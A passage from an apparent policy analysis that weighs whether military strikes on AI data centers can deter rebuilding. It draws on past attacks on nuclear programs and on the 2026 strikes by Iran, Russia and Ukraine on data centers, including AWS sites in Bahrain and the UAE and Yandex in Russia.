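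It also counts attacks that governments only considered. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. The governments that own most of the world's AI compute would be at least as dangerous to attack as China was then.

Attackers already at war have sometimes prevented rebuilding without making any demand. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear researchers, but the Germans had it running again within months. After American bombers hit it that November, the Germans gave up on the plant and tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr repeatedly between 1984 and 1988, and Iran resumed serious work there only in the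 1990s. In both cases the attackers used brute force, which worked as long as they could keep reaching the target. They also had little additional retaliation to fear because they were already at war.

The results of peacetime strikes look worse. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that a limited strike may halt a program temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. This describes Iraq after 1981 well but does not apply to Syria at all.

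### From centrifuges to chips

Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a public claim from the effects of other factors. Rebuilding stopped for years in two of them, Syria and Iraq in the 1990s. Even if all five were independent and comparable, two successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate from about 5 to 85 percent. They aren't independent, because they involve only three target countries, and the United States, Israel or both were on the other side every time.

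All three countries were also weak compared with their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. Iraq and Iran were under sanctions for much of the time, and Syria depended on a foreign supplier. Such a country might well be unable to replace its AI chips if the main producers refused to sell to it, regardless of any threats. These cases are much weaker evidence of what the United States or China would do.

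Countries that attacked nuclear programs could also draw on a treaty that forbids most countries to build the bomb and an agency with decades of experience in checking compliance. AI has no comparable treaty or agency. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also keeps falling, whereas the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

Hiding a large AI project would probably be harder than hiding an enrichment plant, since big data centers use far more electricity. But chips are much more common than centrifuges. Companies have sold millions of chips, while ordinary customers can't buy a centrifuge cascade.

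Iran's missile and drone factories may therefore be a better guide to chips than its enrichment plants. Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran is rebuilding these factories and restocking its arsenal (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*). The White House disputes this. If the officials are right, Iran has restored weapons it needed immediately and could make fairly quickly, even while its attackers were threatening to strike again.

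Companies also have a financial reason to rebuild data centers, because they lose income for as long as the centers stay closed. Assad had no such reason to rebuild his reactor, which had no customers.

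## What attacks on data centers in 2026 did to rebuilding

Governments began to bomb data centers in 2026. Hackers had attacked data centers for years, but CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the physical attacks as new. Iran hit several in the Persian Gulf, the United States hit one in Iran, and Russia and Ukraine hit each other's.

These attacks are the best evidence so far of what owners do after losing large computing sites, although they test the argument about rebuilding only indirectly. All of them happened in wars that had started for other reasons, so the attackers had less extra retaliation to fear and there was little doubt about who they were. No attacker was trying to end AI development, and none is known to have told an owner not to rebuild, so the owners' decisions to rebuild or give up were not responses to a threat against rebuilding.

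| Attack or threat | Claim | Demand | Assurance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon's sites, March and July | Yes, with a military reason | None known to Amazon | None known | Amazon moved customers away and promised new equipment |
| Russia on Ukrainian sites, from September | Yes | None known | None known | Ukraine struck Russian data centers |
| Ukraine on Russian sites, October | Yes, as retaliation | At most an implied one | At most an implied one | Yandex lost computing power that is hard to replace |
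| Iran's threat of November 30 | Yes, by a named official | Do not restart the war | Implied | President Trump had already spoken against a new attack |

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. At first Amazon said only that "objects" had struck its Emirati site and caused a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). By the next evening it reported direct strikes on two sites and a drone landing near the third (Fortune, 2026).

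Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The Guard also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike. In July, after the ceasefire collapsed, Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again and gave much the same reason. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that a Guard spokesperson called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

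Amazon therefore knew who had attacked it and why, and had good reason to expect more attacks, but it did not know how to prevent them. In its reported statements, Iran did not offer to spare Amazon if it gave up its military work, which includes part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud program. Iran would also have struggled to check whether Amazon had stopped that work. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that one data center can hold military data and serve ordinary businesses at the same time.

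Iran may have meant the damage to Amazon as a punishment to compel Washington rather than Amazon. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies as a way of pressing the United States toward a ceasefire. A ceasefire did follow, but nobody can say how much the damage to data centers contributed to it. Iran was also attacking refineries and blocking the Strait of Hormuz, and the resulting fuel crisis presumably worried American officials much more than an outage at Amazon.

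The attacks may also have been aimed at the Gulf's foreign investors. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran wanted to make them nervous about the region's AI projects but failed. Iran's own explanation was narrower, and attacks can frighten investors without being meant to.

The United States responded to Iran's attacks by hitting an Iranian data center, according to CNN. The two countries were already at war, so the claim of responsibility probably made little difference.

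### Amazon's repairs

At the end of April, Amazon expected to need several months to restore its operations in Bahrain and the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced it could not recover some of what it had lost. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that the damage had effectively taken the whole Bahrain operation offline. In the UAE, AWS could not recover the data in one of its three zones, groups of data centers that it keeps separate so that they won't all fail together.

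In the September announcement, AWS gave up on data and other resources that customers had kept only at the damaged sites. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The announcement was not a decision against rebuilding, and AWS has committed to replacing the damaged equipment.

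The repairs were slower than one might expect from a simple model, which estimated that replacing the world's chips would take about nine months. AWS was repairing only a few sites and could buy new equipment. But few companies would want to fill a building with new servers while missiles were still landing nearby, and the July attack made that caution look sensible. If Iran had been enforcing a ban on rebuilding, the July attack would have been its second strike. But Iran said it attacked because of Amazon's military work and did not mention the repairs, so Amazon could not have learned from the attack that an empty site would be safe.

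The loss also barely changed the total amount of AI compute. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas, and it could move customers to data centers on other continents. If attackers destroyed most of the world's compute, owners would have no spare capacity elsewhere, so the recovery of Amazon's customers is a poor guide to what would happen then.

### Moving, hardening and paying more

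The UAE's plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, is the best test of whether the attacks discouraged building. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that the campus's first phase, a one-gigawatt project with OpenAI and other American companies, was a possible target. By September, Emirati officials were considering a network of smaller data centers around the country instead of one campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They were also considering air defenses and underground buildings.

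Work on the first phase was due to continue, with some changes to protect it. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that it was keeping the details under review. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

The Emirati government still wants its five gigawatts and is trying to make them harder to destroy. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicted that owners would adapt to sabotage this way, and the UAE has started to do so after only a few attacks. In the earlier formula for a second strike, the UAE is trying to lower an attacker's chance of success. None of this is coerced restraint, in which an owner leaves compute unbuilt because it expects an attack if it builds and safety if it doesn't.

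Other builders in the Gulf carried on too. In September, Fattah and colleagues reported that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was going ahead with plans for more than six gigawatts. The developer of the Emirati campus said it had seen no slowdown in demand and would deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. Amazon itself announced new capacity in Saudi Arabia. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported that speakers at a forum in June expected major companies to stay in the region. Companies and governments that have already spent billions on a project have a reason to sound confident, but they have also kept spending.

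The UAE can keep building partly because its main supplier, the United States, supports it. During 2026 the Trump administration eased its export restrictions so that G42 and some other companies could buy advanced AI chips without asking for permission each time. The analyst Sebastian Sons told DW that the UAE had invested so much in AI that it could no longer turn back. In the decision model, the UAE has a high B, the value a state puts on compute, so threats against new data centers would have to be very credible to stop it.

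Protection may also be fairly cheap. A security company told Fattah and colleagues that measures such as perimeter walls and protection for servers would add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. In the earlier model, where a data center is worth 10 and costs 3, adding 6 percent raises the cost by 0.18, so the owner gains if protection lowers the chance of losing the site by even two percentage points. If building underground doubled the cost, it would have to lower that chance by more than 30 points for the owner to gain.

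The company sells blast-proof panels, so its estimate may be optimistic. The estimate also doesn't seem to include air defenses or tunnels. Brookings warns that even the more expensive measures may not reliably stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones, and that attackers could disrupt the power supply instead. An insurer quoted by CNN thought owners could do little to protect such buildings from bombs. Owners mostly rely on a second data center elsewhere.

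Insurance has become much more expensive in the Gulf, and some insurers won't cover certain risks. Higher premiums might stop a barely profitable project, but a government that considers AI essential can pay them or accept the risk itself. According to an adviser interviewed by Fattah and colleagues, some international investors are waiting to see what happens, while others are investing almost as heavily as before. The first group's hesitation is the closest thing to restraint in the Gulf, though Iran never promised that their property would be safe if they waited.

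Companies may build elsewhere. Soon after the March attacks, investors and analysts expected companies to spread their data over more locations, with Europe gaining business, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). They thought the UAE might also have to look abroad for sites. Some people in Washington wanted to move AI work out of the Gulf altogether, which Soliman opposed in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026). Such a move would be a success for Iran if it wanted American data centers out of the region, but an attacker that wanted less AI compute in the world would gain only the time lost in moving.

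It is also hard to tell which changes the war caused. OpenAI has pulled back from some of its planned sites in other countries since last year, so if it also left the UAE, fear of Iran might not be the reason. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in late September. Within about two weeks it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). The mocking phrase in the title came from Russia's Defense Ministry. Ukrainians could learn from it who was responsible, but not what they could do to make the attacks stop.

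Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine and much of the country's AI research. Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers in four days, starting on October 8, and shut two down completely, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). People in dozens of Russian cities, and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, could not order taxis or use banking services.

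President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged the first strike the same day. He said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and still was, and added, "We hit back." This makes the strike retaliation. It may also have been an attempt at compellence, since Russia could infer that Ukraine would stop if Russia did, but Zelensky did not make that offer in the remarks that Meduza quoted. He also promised a response to two Russian attacks that had just killed dozens of civilians.

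Russia's leaders had little reason to think that sparing Ukraine's data centers would protect their own. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had spent months attacking infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on. Ukraine would probably have wanted to damage Yandex for economic reasons anyway. Pauly's assurance dilemma is especially severe in a war like this, because each side has many other reasons to attack.

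Ukraine's response is discouraging for a state that hopes to stop rebuilding by claiming responsibility for its strikes. Russia had openly destroyed data centers, and Ukraine responded by destroying Russian ones. A country that had lost most of its compute could likewise destroy the data centers its attacker still had.

Ukraine then struck an unfinished data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. An attacker enforcing a ban on new compute would also want to hit sites before they opened, so that the owner paid for construction and got nothing. But Ukraine had not announced a ban on new data centers, and Sberbank was not replacing anything that Yandex had lost, so the strike shows only that a state will sometimes attack a site under construction during a war. Even without a ban, builders elsewhere in Russia might wonder whether their own sites would be attacked.

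By October 23, Ukraine had hit five facilities in five regions, including one belonging to the social network VKontakte. Experts thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

The chips may be the hardest part to replace. Yandex kept its three supercomputers in the data centers that Ukraine hit, and they run on Nvidia A100 chips, introduced in 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble getting more, because it has lacked access to advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some chips may have survived. After the first strike, Yandex said it did not yet know whether it could restore the equipment there. Russia might also smuggle in replacements, since some of Nvidia's newer chips are portable enough, according to Brookings.

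If Yandex fails to replace its supercomputers, it will be because it could not buy the chips, not because Ukraine deterred it. Amazon lost equipment too, but it can order more. The comparison suggests that an embargo may prolong the effect of a strike more than a threat does, at least against a country that can't make its own advanced chips. The governments that impose export restrictions are also known and can say what would get them lifted, and the restrictions don't require bombing a second site.

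An embargo would be far less useful against a country that makes its own chips or has a willing supplier. Russia was also a minor AI power before the strikes; a university aligned with the Kremlin put it three to five years behind the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore expects the strikes to have very little effect on the global race to develop AI.

### Iran's threat of November 2026

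On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made the clearest threat yet against AI data centers. He told CNN that if the United States restarted the war, Iran would hit data centers that American companies are building in the region. He said this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He had made a similar threat in October, which the Iranian state outlet Press TV publicized in *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026).

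Rezaei's threat has most of what an anonymous strike lacks. He gave his name and office, said what would trigger an attack and what Iran would hit, and implied that the data centers would be safe if the United States did not restart the war. Iran had already shown it was willing to attack such sites by doing so twice.

Iran's threat against data centers is meant to deter an American attack, not the building of AI. The data centers are useful to Iran as hostages only while they are unharmed. Iran would have more to threaten if American companies built more of them within its reach, whereas an attacker trying to stop AI would want fewer. If the UAE hides and disperses its data centers, it will weaken Iran's threat without reducing the amount of compute.

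It is also not entirely clear what would cross Iran's red line. The United States has kept up a naval blockade and continued what it calls limited or defensive strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war*. Iran considers the blockade itself an act of war. Ackerman (2026), in *Iran To Trump*, suspects that Rezaei meant a heavier bombing campaign than the one already under way. If so, American officials would have to guess how much heavier the bombing could get before Iran acted.

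Iran's ability to cause an economic collapse is doubtful. Stephen N R notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei gave no evidence Iran could do this, that Gulf states have intercepted Iranian attacks, and that the United States is expected to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. But an exaggerated threat can still deter. Losing several new data centers would be expensive, and an American president might want to avoid having to explain that loss to investors.

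The companies that own the data centers can do little to comply, because they don't decide whether the United States goes to war. They can leave, protect their buildings or lobby. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks Iran wants Gulf governments to lobby Washington against another attack, according to *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (文, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times. He expects the threat to change where companies build and what they pay, but not to end the Gulf's ambitions.

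As Brookings points out, no agreement between those companies and a host government can guarantee that a data center won't be attacked. Only Iran could give that assurance. According to Ackerman, Iran's own conditions for ending the war are generally understood to include relief from sanctions and a guarantee against further attacks. Rezaei complained that Vice President JD Vance had signed the June agreement and Trump had then torn it up.

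It is too early to say whether the threat has worked, and a lack of American attacks would not prove that it had. On November 29, the day before CNN published the interview, Trump told the news site Axios that nobody should launch a new round of strikes on Iran until Israel had a stable government. The threat from October might have influenced him, but so might the cost of the war and his party's losses in the midterm elections. He may also change his mind without saying so. By one account, he said the day before the February attack that he had not decided, although he had already given the order.
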